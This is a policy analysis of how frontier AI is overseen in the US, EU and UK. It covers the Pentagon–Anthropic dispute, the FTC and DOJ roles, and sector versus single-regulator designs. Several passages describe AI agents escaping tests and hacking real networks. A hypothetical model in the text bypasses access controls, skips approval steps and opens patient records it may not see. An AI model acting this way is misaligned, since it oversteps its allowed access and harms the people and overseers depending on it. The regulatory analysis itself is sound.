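The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

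Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February 2026 to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

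Just over an hour before the deadline, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. On 3 March, he formally found that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond first, and misread one of the laws, which covers sabotage by an "adversary". She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but couldn't impose such broad penalties for these reasons.

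On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate how a product works. The majority said Anthropic had done this by training restrictions into Claude, and that its motive didn't matter, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law didn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

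The dissent's argument is stronger. A buyer needs protection from a supplier who secretly changes a product, but it can respond to an openly stated restriction by refusing to buy. The majority's reading could also apply to almost any safety training, because all such training changes what a model will do.

Other agencies meanwhile wanted Anthropic's help. The NSA, though part of the Pentagon, kept working with the company after Hegseth's decision, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). In April, Susie Wiles and other officials discussed Mythos with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The government was still discussing work with the company on Mythos in a range of sensitive areas when Lin ruled in August. Amodei signed the White House Accord four days after the appeals court upheld the exclusion.

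Some of this has an innocent explanation. A general may refuse a model that won't operate autonomous weapons, while an NSA analyst may find the same model very useful for spotting software flaws. But it is hard to justify one part of the Pentagon calling a supplier an urgent risk while another works with it. An interagency body with real influence over its members should have made them agree on one position.

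The dispute also suggests that contracts are an unreliable way to enforce safety, because the government can use its buying power to demand weaker safeguards as well as stronger ones. Anthropic has a particular reason to be wary of the incident-reporting committee that Emil Michael leads, because he wrote the memorandum justifying the company's designation.

### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

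The FTC's power to demand information may be more useful for frontier AI. It can order a company to provide documents, written answers or testimony, and can ask a court to enforce the order. The agency doesn't need to show first that anyone broke the law. In January 2024, it sent compulsory orders to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*).

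The FTC's current inquiry is about possible harm to consumers. The agency opened it in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing Axios, reports that the agency also wanted marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives.

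These demands could let an investigator compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its engineers wrote to each other after an agent escaped. They could reveal much more than the voluntary reports described earlier, because the company wouldn't choose which documents to hand over. At the start of October, the FTC hadn't said whether it had found violations or what might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

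The FTC has more power to investigate companies than to punish them. It can usually fine a company only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule, so a first case often ends with a promise to behave better. If the company breaks that promise, the FTC can fine it. Facebook, for example, settled a privacy case with the FTC in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking that settlement.

### Could the FTC enforce the White House Accord?

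The Accord's promises are voluntary, but the FTC has enforced voluntary promises before. From 2000 to 2015, American companies could choose to join a scheme called Safe Harbor by promising to handle Europeans' personal data according to certain principles. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to belong or to follow the principles, because those claims misled the public.

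A similar case under the Accord would depend on what a company told its customers. Here are three possible breaches:

- A developer misses the 31 January 2027 date for minimum standards on internal controls. This would be a weak case, because a missed date doesn't prove that the promise was false when the company made it, and few customers would have relied on it.
- A developer's agent hacks a hospital. The companies promised only to work to prevent this, so the FTC would have to show that the developer had made little real effort.
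- A developer advertises that an outside auditor checks all of its models, but it has kept its most capable internal model from the auditor. This would be a much stronger case, because the claim is specific, false and aimed at customers.

Even in the third case, the developer could say that customers don't care about a model they can't use. The FTC, which protects small businesses and other organisations as well as individuals, might answer that hospitals and banks choose a supplier partly because they trust its controls. If the developer had made its promise only in the document it signed with Trump, it could also argue that the promise was a political statement and not advertising.

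The FTC could probably punish some lies about compliance with the Accord, but it would struggle to punish non-compliance alone. This gives cautious companies another reason to keep their public statements vague.

The FTC's chair would face a conflict as well. Andrew Ferguson helps lead the task force that agreed on the dates with the companies, and after the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling the president can fire him. He might find it awkward to sue a company over an agreement the president calls a success. State attorneys general don't have this conflict. Eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in October 2026, and they could bring similar cases over false claims about audits.

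### Computer crime and the Justice Department's task force

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Among other offences, it makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Someone who tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers can be as guilty of this as if he had typed the commands himself. Nicole Argentieri of the Justice Department said in a 2024 speech that prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where AI made an offence significantly more dangerous (*Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*).

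A developer whose agent escapes from a test is harder to prosecute. The engineers may have intended the agent to attack a practice network, not knowing it would attack a real one. Companies can be criminally liable for what their employees do at work, but software isn't an employee, and the law doesn't recognise it as having criminal intent. Prosecutors would have a better case if staff saw the agent entering someone else's system and let it continue. Civil law is usually a better way to make developers pay for carelessness, even if Clayton is right that they should be responsible for what their products do.

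Attorney General Todd Blanche created the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October 2026, and the department announced it on 5 November. National Law Review quotes six functions from the memorandum. The task force is to organise the department's AI cases, prevent conflicts between investigations, recommend priorities and act as the main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It is also to take over an earlier AI task force and coordinate the civil suits the department brings. Finally, it is to write guidance on prosecuting AI-related crimes and judging companies' compliance measures, and to advise on proposed laws and rules.

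The FBI, the department's antitrust, civil, criminal, fraud and national security divisions, and two other offices each send a representative. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, two senior officials under Blanche, lead the group.

The task force can request notice from prosecutors of new investigations, charges and settlements. This process isn't supposed to slow cases down, and prosecutors can skip it in urgent situations, such as an imminent threat to the public or a risk of losing evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The memorandum doesn't appear to require prosecutors to get the task force's approval.

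Requiring local offices to notify Washington makes sense when an AI agent attacks victims in several states and each office opens its own case. But it also means that officials in Washington learn of an investigation before charges are filed, and it gives the company's lawyers another place to argue against those charges. National Law Review predicts that the process will slow investigations somewhat. The larger concern is that an administration that wants American developers to win could pressure prosecutors without formally refusing permission.

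Guidance on compliance may affect developers more than any prosecution. Federal prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it and what settlement to accept. If the task force wrote that a good programme includes monitoring agents, keeping their logs and reporting escapes quickly, companies would have a strong reason to take these steps even if no statute required them.

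Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the earlier task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court, as CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported. The new group has taken over its staff and open matters, so the same officials may be deciding how to punish the misuse of AI while trying to strike down state laws meant to prevent some of it.

### What purpose-built enforcement would add

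In June, Commerce had no option between asking Anthropic for a fix and restricting two whole models. A statute written for frontier developers could let an AI enforcement agency start with smaller penalties. The agency could first issue a written warning with a deadline, then impose a daily fine, then order the developer to disable one dangerous ability, and suspend the model only if these steps failed or the danger was immediate. If such an agency could have ordered Anthropic to block certain security tasks in Fable 5 for a few days, millions of people could have kept using the model for everything else.

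The task force would also need a right to inspect developers. The FTC can demand a company's documents, but it would have trouble learning how an internal model behaves if nobody at the company had tested the model properly. Bank examiners can review a bank's records and systems without suspecting it of wrongdoing. Inspectors with similar powers could test internal models, check that the company keeps logs of its AI agents' actions, and confirm that it fixed the problems it had promised to fix.

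Deadlines should apply to the government as well as the company. Lutnick's order had no end date, so Anthropic couldn't tell its customers how long they would wait. An emergency order could expire automatically unless officials produced evidence to renew it. The FRONTIER Act would set such limits, although an initial emergency order under it could last up to 45 days, more than twice as long as the June restrictions.

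Aviation offers a good model for appeals. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The board has five days to answer that question and 60 days to decide the full appeal.

Under the same timetable, Anthropic could have asked for a review by 14 June and had an answer by 19 June. Either it would have got its models back 11 days before Commerce lifted the last controls, or an independent body would have confirmed that the danger justified keeping them offline.

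Finding people to hear the case would be the hard part, because they would need security clearances and enough technical knowledge to judge a disputed jailbreak within days. CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, has the right expertise but may be too close to the White House to be neutral. The federal judges who would hear appeals under the FRONTIER Act would be independent, but they would still need someone who works for neither side to test the model.

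## Coordination compared with sector-by-sector rules and a single regulator

If Congress wants inspections, graduated penalties and quick appeals for frontier developers, it has to decide who should run them. It could divide the work among existing regulators, give it to a coordinating body or create one regulator for the models themselves.

### The case for each design

One advantage of sector-by-sector rules is that the regulators already exist. A bank supervisor has a statute, examiners who visit banks and a good idea of which failures matter. This knowledge is useful because an error such as a wrong date is a nuisance in a bank's marketing but could be dangerous in a hospital prescription. Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, supported this approach in the House of Lords in June 2026. He opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to follow common principles while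 weighing their duties on growth and innovation, according to Hansard (2026), the record of parliamentary debates.

Under this design, nobody has to examine a model before a customer uses it. Supporters can reply that customers will demand testing. If bank supervisors insist on evidence of testing, developers that want to sell to banks will have to produce some. That should work for risks the bank itself bears. A bank will ask whether the model leaks account numbers, but it has little reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone make a virus.

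A coordinating body can start within weeks and draw on specialists from across the government. It is also easy to change, which is useful while officials are still learning which risks are serious. But it can be hard to tell who is responsible for its decisions. Five Democratic senators called the administration's oversight of frontier models unpredictable (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Naming one agency to answer for each decision would help, but each agency would still have only the powers its own statute gives it.

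A single regulator would have clear responsibility, and Congress could let it act while a developer is training a model or using it internally, before any bank or hospital is involved. It could also keep permanent staff who understand frontier models. Nat Purser told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee, so this expertise matters more as the technology advances.

But a new agency takes time to build and can later lose its capacity. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later. In 2025, the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff. A single AI regulator would also give developers one obvious target for lobbying.

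Supporters of a single regulator respond that Congress could put it inside an existing department and limit it to the largest developers. The campaign group ControlAI proposes funding it through fees on the companies it regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for part of its work. Fees would offer some protection from budget cuts. But the FDA collects fees from many companies, while an AI regulator might depend on about six, and each could use its share of the funding as leverage.

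ControlAI advises against putting the regulator in the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies. The same concern applies to a coordinating body led by an intelligence chief.

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union has gone furthest toward a single regulator for models. The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to supervise providers of general-purpose models across the 27 member states. National authorities oversee how companies and public bodies use AI. For example, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans would usually answer to its national financial supervisor.

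A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, even if training has not ended. The AI Office can demand documents and test the model. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw the model from the European market.

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine providers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

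By early December 2026, the Office had held its full powers for only four months, so it had little record to judge. Its investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in was an early test. Unlike the Super Intelligence Force, the Office could open the investigation without persuading another agency to act.

The European design leaves a gap before a model is released, because the AI Act mainly covers models that providers put on the European market. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff in California may have few obligations to the AI Office, even if the model is more capable than anything the company sells.

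The Office isn't independent either, because it belongs to the Commission, which also wants Europe to have a competitive AI industry. It had about 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom worked on the safety of the most capable models. National authorities have been even slower. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming theirs, and the duties for most high-risk uses of AI had not taken effect by the end of 2026.

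The Act does connect the two levels. If a national authority can't finish an investigation because it can't get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. This should help small authorities that can't afford their own AI specialists, but 30 days is a long time if an agent is still misbehaving.

### The United Kingdom's regulators and its testing institute

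In 2023, the British government asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, including safety and transparency, in their own fields. At least 13 British regulators now have some responsibility for AI, and none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

Four UK regulators, covering competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct, coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum has no legal powers of its own. For a year from April 2024, it ran a service that gave companies a joint answer to questions involving more than one of its members. This was a sensible way to help companies that wanted to comply, but the medicines regulator isn't a member, so a company selling diagnostic software would still have had to ask it separately.

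The government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test frontier models but gave it no statutory powers. It can't demand access to a model, order a developer to fix one or delay a release, so its influence depends on developers wanting its advice.

A dispute in early 2026 showed how a sector law can cover only part of a problem. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images that people had made with the Grok chatbot. It later said that the Online Safety Act didn't let it investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service. The Act covered social networks more fully than chatbots, even though the same model could produce the same image on either service.

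British opinion has moved toward a central body. In 2020, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister, concluded that existing regulators could adapt, according to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*. In February 2026, regulators told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that they needed more money and closer cooperation, and that legal powers alone wouldn't be enough. The same month, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, argued in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) that the country could no longer accept a "wait and see, voluntary" approach. He had introduced a bill in 2023 to create an AI authority that would look for gaps between regulators and align their work.

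In September 2026, the human rights committee went further and called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. That month, the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy, proposed a watchdog independent of government and industry that could require audits and block deployments (MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026)).

These proposals would create a different kind of regulator from the EU's AI Office. The watchdog would cover the use of AI across the public sector, so its staff might deal with both welfare decisions and a model's hacking skills. A broad remit would avoid some gaps, but frontier safety could end up as a small part of the watchdog's work.

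The UK government's own plan was much narrower. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In evidence published by Parliament, a witness said the government had described the scope of its promised bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to do little about systems such as ChatGPT. By September 2026, the government still hadn't introduced the bill.

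A single regulator would also face the shortage of money that the regulators described. But it could build one team of AI specialists, while 13 regulators would have to compete for the same people.

### What biotechnology shows about coordination

The United States has long experience of regulating a new technology through several agencies. In 1986, the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Its authors decided that existing laws were mostly good enough for genetically engineered products, so they divided the products among three agencies:

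- the Agriculture Department handles plants that might be pests or spread them;
- the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles pesticides, including those that a plant produces itself, and some microbes;
- the FDA handles food, drugs and, in most cases, engineered animals.

The 1986 US Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology called for a lead agency and coordinated reviews when a product concerned more than one agency. Corn that makes its own insecticide, for example, involves the Department of Agriculture, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Food and Drug Administration.

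The framework has lasted 40 years, so coordination needn't be short-lived. But all three agencies had statutory power to regulate products, and two could refuse to approve many of the products they reviewed. No member of the Super Intelligence Force has comparable powers over frontier models.

The framework's age also makes its gaps easier to see. In 2011, the Agriculture Department decided it couldn't regulate a new herbicide-tolerant grass because the developer hadn't used genetic material from a plant pest. The grass might still have spread and become a difficult weed, but the department's authority depended on how the company had made it, which was a poor guide to what it might do.

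Other products were a poor fit for the agency that regulated them. The FDA regulated a fast-growing salmon under the law on animal drugs, treating the added DNA as the drug. The company first approached the agency in the 1990s and got approval in 2015. Oversight of a mosquito engineered to reduce wild mosquito populations moved from the FDA to the EPA in 2017, after the developer had spent years working with the FDA.

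Dividing the work also made it harder to follow products after approval. In 1998, the EPA allowed a type of corn called StarLink for animal feed but not for human food, because it might cause allergies. Two years later, people found it in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. The decision made sense in principle, but nobody could keep the two supplies of corn apart.

The Government Accountability Office reviewed the system in 2008 and counted six known unauthorised releases of engineered crops into food, animal feed or crops meant for either. It found no evidence that they had harmed health, though some had cost farmers export sales. The three agencies had no coordinated programme for checking whether approved crops caused problems later. In 2017, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine judged the framework flexible but found that the way agencies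 had defined their jurisdiction could leave gaps or duplicate work.

These gaps were tolerable partly because crops grow slowly and most of the products turned out to be safe. A developer can release a new AI model to millions of people in a day, so officials would have much less time to decide which agency is responsible for examining it.

### What Congress has considered

U.S. senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King set out the choice between these designs in an April 2024 letter. They proposed a framework for extreme risks from biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if they were general-purpose or meant for work in one of those fields.

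Developers would notify the overseer before training, protect the model from theft and get a licence before release. The licence could have tiers, so that a low-risk model might qualify for open release while a riskier one could go only to customers the developer had vetted. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would also have to check who their customers were.

The senators left open who should do all this, offering four options: an interagency body like CFIUS, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. Whichever Congress chose, they wanted it to combine AI scientists with weapons specialists on loan from other agencies. The designs would therefore differ less, because even a new agency would start with borrowed experts.

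MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) objected that the framework dealt only with people misusing AI. MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wanted the framework to also cover models that escape human control. After the incidents of summer 2026, the omission looks serious. Covering these models would also affect the choice of overseer, since weapons specialists know a lot about what terrorists might want but not much about why an AI agent disobeys its operator.

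The senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, eventually chose the Commerce Department. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Maggie Hassan's office, describes a new AI Safety Review Office whose leader would need Senate confirmation. The office would have had 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a presumption in favor of approving its release. This was more favorable to developers than the earlier proposal, which had no such presumption. The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), and it lapsed two weeks later when the congressional term ended.

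In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers to have very large models tested at the Energy Department before putting them on the market (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A developer that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The department's laboratories are a good place to test for weapons risks because they have powerful computers and long experience handling secrets, but their staff know less about banks, hospitals and ordinary consumers.

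Warner's July 2026 Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, comes closest to putting a coordinating body into U.S. law. It would create an AI Risk Board within NIST. NIST, the Commerce Secretary, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose at least one member, and the Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies.

The board would publish best practices and develop a way to measure dangerous abilities. A developer would have to give the NSA its model, including the weights, at least 21 days before release. If the developer didn't, the Attorney General could give it seven days to comply and then seek a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

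The division of work is clear, but the board would have little power. It couldn't block a release, and the NSA's security advice would be voluntary. The minimum fine comes to $36.5 million a year, which a company with billions in revenue could afford, though a court could set a higher one. The board would decide by majority vote, but the bill doesn't limit how many members each agency may choose, so one agency could in theory appoint enough to outvote the rest.

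On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act (Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026)), which would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis, as ArcaMax reported. Seven weeks later, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which instead gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and never mentions CAISI, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The Commerce Secretary could appoint this official without Senate confirmation, which would fill the post faster but give Congress less control over an important job in AI regulation.

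Anthropic has lobbied for its own AI safety bill. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model. No other agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such limits after its disputes with Commerce and the Pentagon. Still, requiring a judge's approval would address the worry about arbitrary shutdowns, though it would cause some delay.

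OpenAI has also asked for more than voluntary promises. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for "durable institutions" and harmonised laws. A company can support both in general and still fight hard over who has the power to stop its models.

Most of these proposals give the Commerce Department a central role. It already has CAISI, the export-control bureau and working relationships with developers. But its main job is to promote American business, so it may be reluctant to delay a successful American product.

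Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, is among the lawmakers who prefer an independent agency (Crowell & Moring describes his plan). Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework relies instead on NIST standards and independent audits before release (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Her plan may matter more because she is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair it from January.

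A single regulator could still answer to many congressional committees. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission complained that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, which might avoid some of this duplication, but he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader on 1 December. The winner, Chuck Schumer, hadn't said whether he supported the idea, according to Lau and colleagues.

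### One model under three designs

Suppose a model is very good at finding software flaws and answering difficult questions about biological viruses. It also has a hidden fault that sometimes leads it to exploit software flaws to get around obstacles. The developer first uses the model internally to improve its own code. A bank then uses it to repair payment software, and a hospital uses it to help doctors interpret tests for infections.

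The table covers federal law only. "Coordination" means the American arrangement as of the end of 2026, and the single regulator is a hypothetical agency with power over a model wherever it runs.

| Stage and design | Who has jurisdiction? | Who tests? | Who learns of a failure? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, sector rules | No agency for the model; the Justice Department for crimes | The developer | Anyone the developer chooses to tell | The developer |
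| Developer, coordination | The same | CAISSI and the NSA, if the developer agrees | CAISSI and the NSA, if the developer reports it | The developer; Commerce might block foreign access |
| Developer, single regulator | The regulator | The regulator, with borrowed specialists | The regulator | The regulator |
| Bank, sector rules | The bank's supervisor | The bank, with checks by its supervisor | The supervisor, within 36 hours if the failure is serious | The bank or its supervisor |
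| Bank, coordination | The same | The same, with advice from CAISSI | The supervisor, which can warn other agencies | The same |
| Bank, single regulator | The regulator | The regulator for the model; the bank for its own setup | The regulator | The regulator, for every customer |
| Hospital, sector rules | The FDA, if the product is a medical device | The product's maker for a device; otherwise the hospital | The FDA and the maker, if a device may have caused a death | The hospital; the FDA for a device |
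| Hospital, coordination | The same | The same, with help from government virologists | The same, and CAISSI if someone reports it there | The same |
| Hospital, single regulator | The regulator | The regulator for the model; the hospital for its own setup | The regulator | The regulator, for every customer |

Sector regulators' authority can sometimes extend to AI developers. Federal bank supervisors can examine some of the companies that provide services to banks, so they might be able to question a developer whose model a bank uses. But the regulator of credit unions, which do much the same work as small banks, lost a similar power at the end of 2001. The FDA's role depends on how a company markets its product. If a software firm sells a model as a tool for diagnosing infections, the tool is probably a medical device, but the FDA may have no authority over a general-purpose assistant that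 a hospital gives its doctors.

Suppose the fault appears in all three places. At the developer, the model breaks into a university's virology laboratory to get data for a task. At the bank, it skips an approval step to install a patch, and payments stop for two hours. At the hospital, it opens patient records that the doctor using it isn't allowed to see.

Under sector rules, a hacking case, a payments failure and a privacy breach would go to different regulators. Each might handle its case competently, but nobody would be responsible for noticing that the cases had the same cause.

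A coordinating body could connect the three reports if it received all of them. Bank supervisors keep much of what they learn confidential, so the agencies would need to agree in advance on what they could share. Even then, officials could do little more than ask the developer to fix the model.

A single regulator would receive three reports about the same model and could order a fix for every customer, but it would know much less about those customers than sector regulators would. Its staff might not realise that the bank was relying on the model to stop an attack, or that switching the model off would delay results for the hospital's sickest patients.

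The virology skill is harder to deal with because it can cause harm without any malfunction. If a hospital researcher learns from the model how to make a virus more contagious, the FDA has no faulty device to investigate. Only the single regulator could require the developer to block such answers.

### How the designs compare

| | Sector regulators | Coordinating body | Single regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
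| Speed | Fast where a law already applies | Weeks to set up, but slow if members disagree | A year or more to set up, then fast |
| Expertise | Strong on uses, weak on models | Broad, but on loan | Strong on models, weak on uses |
| Gaps | Training, internal use and harms outside any sector | The same legal gaps, though officials may notice them sooner | Models below the legal threshold and uses that staff don't understand |
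| Duplication | High, since each regulator may ask for the same tests | Lower if agencies share results | Low for developers, but may repeat sector regulators' work |
| Accountability | Clear within a sector, poor across sectors | Poor unless each decision has a named owner | Clear |
| Risk of capture | Spread across many agencies | High if the body negotiates privately with a few companies | High, because companies have one target |
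| Durability | High | Low without a statute | High in law, but staff and budgets can shrink |

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. It is a risk for all three designs because frontier developers are few and rich, and they employ many of the people the government wants to hire. A single regulator is easier to monitor for capture, since Congress can require its staff to disclose meetings with developers and wait before taking jobs with them. Imposing the same rules on a dozen agencies that lend people to a task force is harder.

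A single regulator can also leave gaps if Congress defines its authority badly. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If better training methods produce dangerous models below that level, the office might have to ask Congress for permission to cover them.

### One body for the model, sector regulators for its uses

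Lawmakers can combine these designs. One body is responsible for what the developer does, including training, security, internal use and testing before release, while sector regulators are responsible for how banks, hospitals and other customers use the model. The EU has adopted this division, although its coverage of internal use is weak.

For the model with the hidden fault, the process could work like this:

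1. The model body tests it during internal use and finds that it sometimes gets around access controls.
2. The body requires the developer to reduce the problem and to tell customers what remains of it.
3. The bank's supervisor uses this information to set conditions, such as keeping the model away from live payment systems until a person approves each change.
4. If something goes wrong at the hospital, the hospital reports it to its usual regulator, which passes the report to the model body within a day.
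5. The model body finds out whether the cause lies in the model or in the hospital's setup. If it is the model, the body can order a fix for everyone. If it is the setup, the hospital and its regulator deal with it.

Coordination keeps bank examiners in charge of banks without requiring each of them to become an expert on frontier models. A developer would also face one set of safety tests instead of a separate set from each customer's regulator.

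Customers often modify a model, though, which makes the boundary harder to draw. A hospital might train one further on its own records. In 2025 guidance, the European Commission suggested treating a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a third is 8 × 10²⁴. Few hospitals would come near that, so nearly all would remain ordinary users under this rule.

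The rule is simple, but computation is a poor measure here because people can remove many of a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. A better rule would also require new tests whenever a customer weakens the safeguards or connects the model to something dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act would create a partial hybrid. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could still regulate how people and organisations use and deploy AI. General laws and rules protecting children would also remain in force.

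The bill's limit on other federal agencies covers only imminent catastrophic risks, so a bank supervisor could probably still order a bank to stop using a model that kept breaking its payment system. The supervisor's authority would be less clear if it feared that the same fault could bring down the whole banking system. Anthropic's draft, as Politico describes it, has a broader ban on suspensions by other agencies. Unless that ban is limited to catastrophic risks, it might stop the FDA from removing an unsafe diagnostic product that runs on a frontier model.

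Congress could avoid this by writing the boundary into the law. The model body alone could order a developer to suspend a model for everyone, while a sector regulator could order the firms it supervises to stop using it. Neither would need the other's permission, but the model body would have to consult the sector regulators before a general suspension unless there was no time.

At very short notice, a hospital or bank could still lose a model it depends on. Sector regulators could prepare for this by requiring every such organisation to show that it can keep running for a few days without the model.
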